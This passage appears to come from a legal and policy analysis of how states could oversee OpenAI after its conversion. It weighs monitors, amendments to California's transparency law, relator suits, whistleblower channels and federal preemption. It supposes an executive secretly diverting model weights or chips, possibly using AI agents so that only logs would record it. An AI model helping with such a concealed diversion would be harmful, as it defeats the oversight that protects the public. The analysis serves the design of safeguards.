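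The attorney general's influence over financing has also shrunk since October 2025, because the conversion is complete and investors' money no longer depends on the states' approval. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings called the 2025 talks "a long and intensive negotiation". Talks that long would not stop an executive who needs only 90 days. The office is still the outsider best placed to undo a public deal, but it is not well positioned to discover a private theft.

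### Proposals for reform

A standing monitor, an outsider with continuing access who reports to the state, would help most with the quiet diversion. The monitor at Mission Hospital could observe whether a service had closed, but one at OpenAI would need records of who was using the unreleased models and how the company had allocated its chips. Without them, the monitor would learn little more than the board does. Courts are reluctant to impose monitors on unwilling organisations, as the NRA judgment showed, so a state should ask for one when a company needs the state's consent. California did not obtain one in 2025 and would now have to get one through its lawsuit or a settlement.

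California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it is aimed at accidents. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so an executive who copied a model and hurt nobody would not trigger a report. A small amendment could remove that condition for thefts by insiders, but the law would still rely on the company to discover the theft and on somebody other than the thief to report it.

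Legal scholars have long proposed letting more people sue. Henry Hansmann argued in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981) that a nonprofit's patrons, meaning its donors and customers, should be able to enforce its duties. At OpenAI, that would let hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users sue, and a competitor could easily become one of them. Widening the relator procedure would be safer, because the attorney general keeps control of the case. For instance, the attorney general could be required to answer a relator's application within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. At present nobody can force the office to act. When Musk named Bonta as a defendant in his suit, Bonta asked to be dismissed, partly on the basis of the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*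 (2025).

None of this would help an engineer who knows about the diversion but is afraid to report it. The same Act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and when reports go to the directors, any director or officer accused in them must be left out. That rule is sensible for this problem, but the channel is for staff who assess safety risks and for reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the Act. Extending it to any employee who reports misuse of models or computing power would be a small change, and the Foundation's independent directors could receive the reports as well. The channel would not work if AI agents did the executive's work, because the only evidence would be the logs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other things, that more people inside and outside a lab know what its best systems can do and how it uses them.

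The easiest change would be to amend the California memorandum, which needs only the agreement of both sides. The amendment could require notice when a Foundation director is removed, when the safety committee's membership changes, and when material assets are sold or exclusively licensed. The first two requirements would expose the executive who replaces directors, and the third would cover the sale scenario. OpenAI would have little reason to agree unless it got something in return, such as a settlement of the November suit.

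### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order directed the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Earlier that year, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and Congress does not appear to have passed a similar one since.

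Neither measure targeted charity law, which applies to museums and AI labs alike. The House text also exempted general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. A claim that an executive stole from a company controlled by a charity should therefore survive even a broad ban. Delaware's rules on directors' duties should too, since states have always governed the companies they charter.

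The claims California filed in November 2026 are more exposed to federal preemption. Unfair competition and nuisance are also general laws, but the state is using them to dictate how a lab tests its models, and OpenAI could argue that this amounts to regulating AI. The transparency Act is the most obvious target because it was written for AI developers. The 2025 agreements fall somewhere in between, because they regulate the safety of AI models but OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. A federal statute that barred states from restricting model development by any means, including by contract, could cast doubt on whether the states can enforce the committee's power to halt a release. It would probably not affect a suit over stolen chips.
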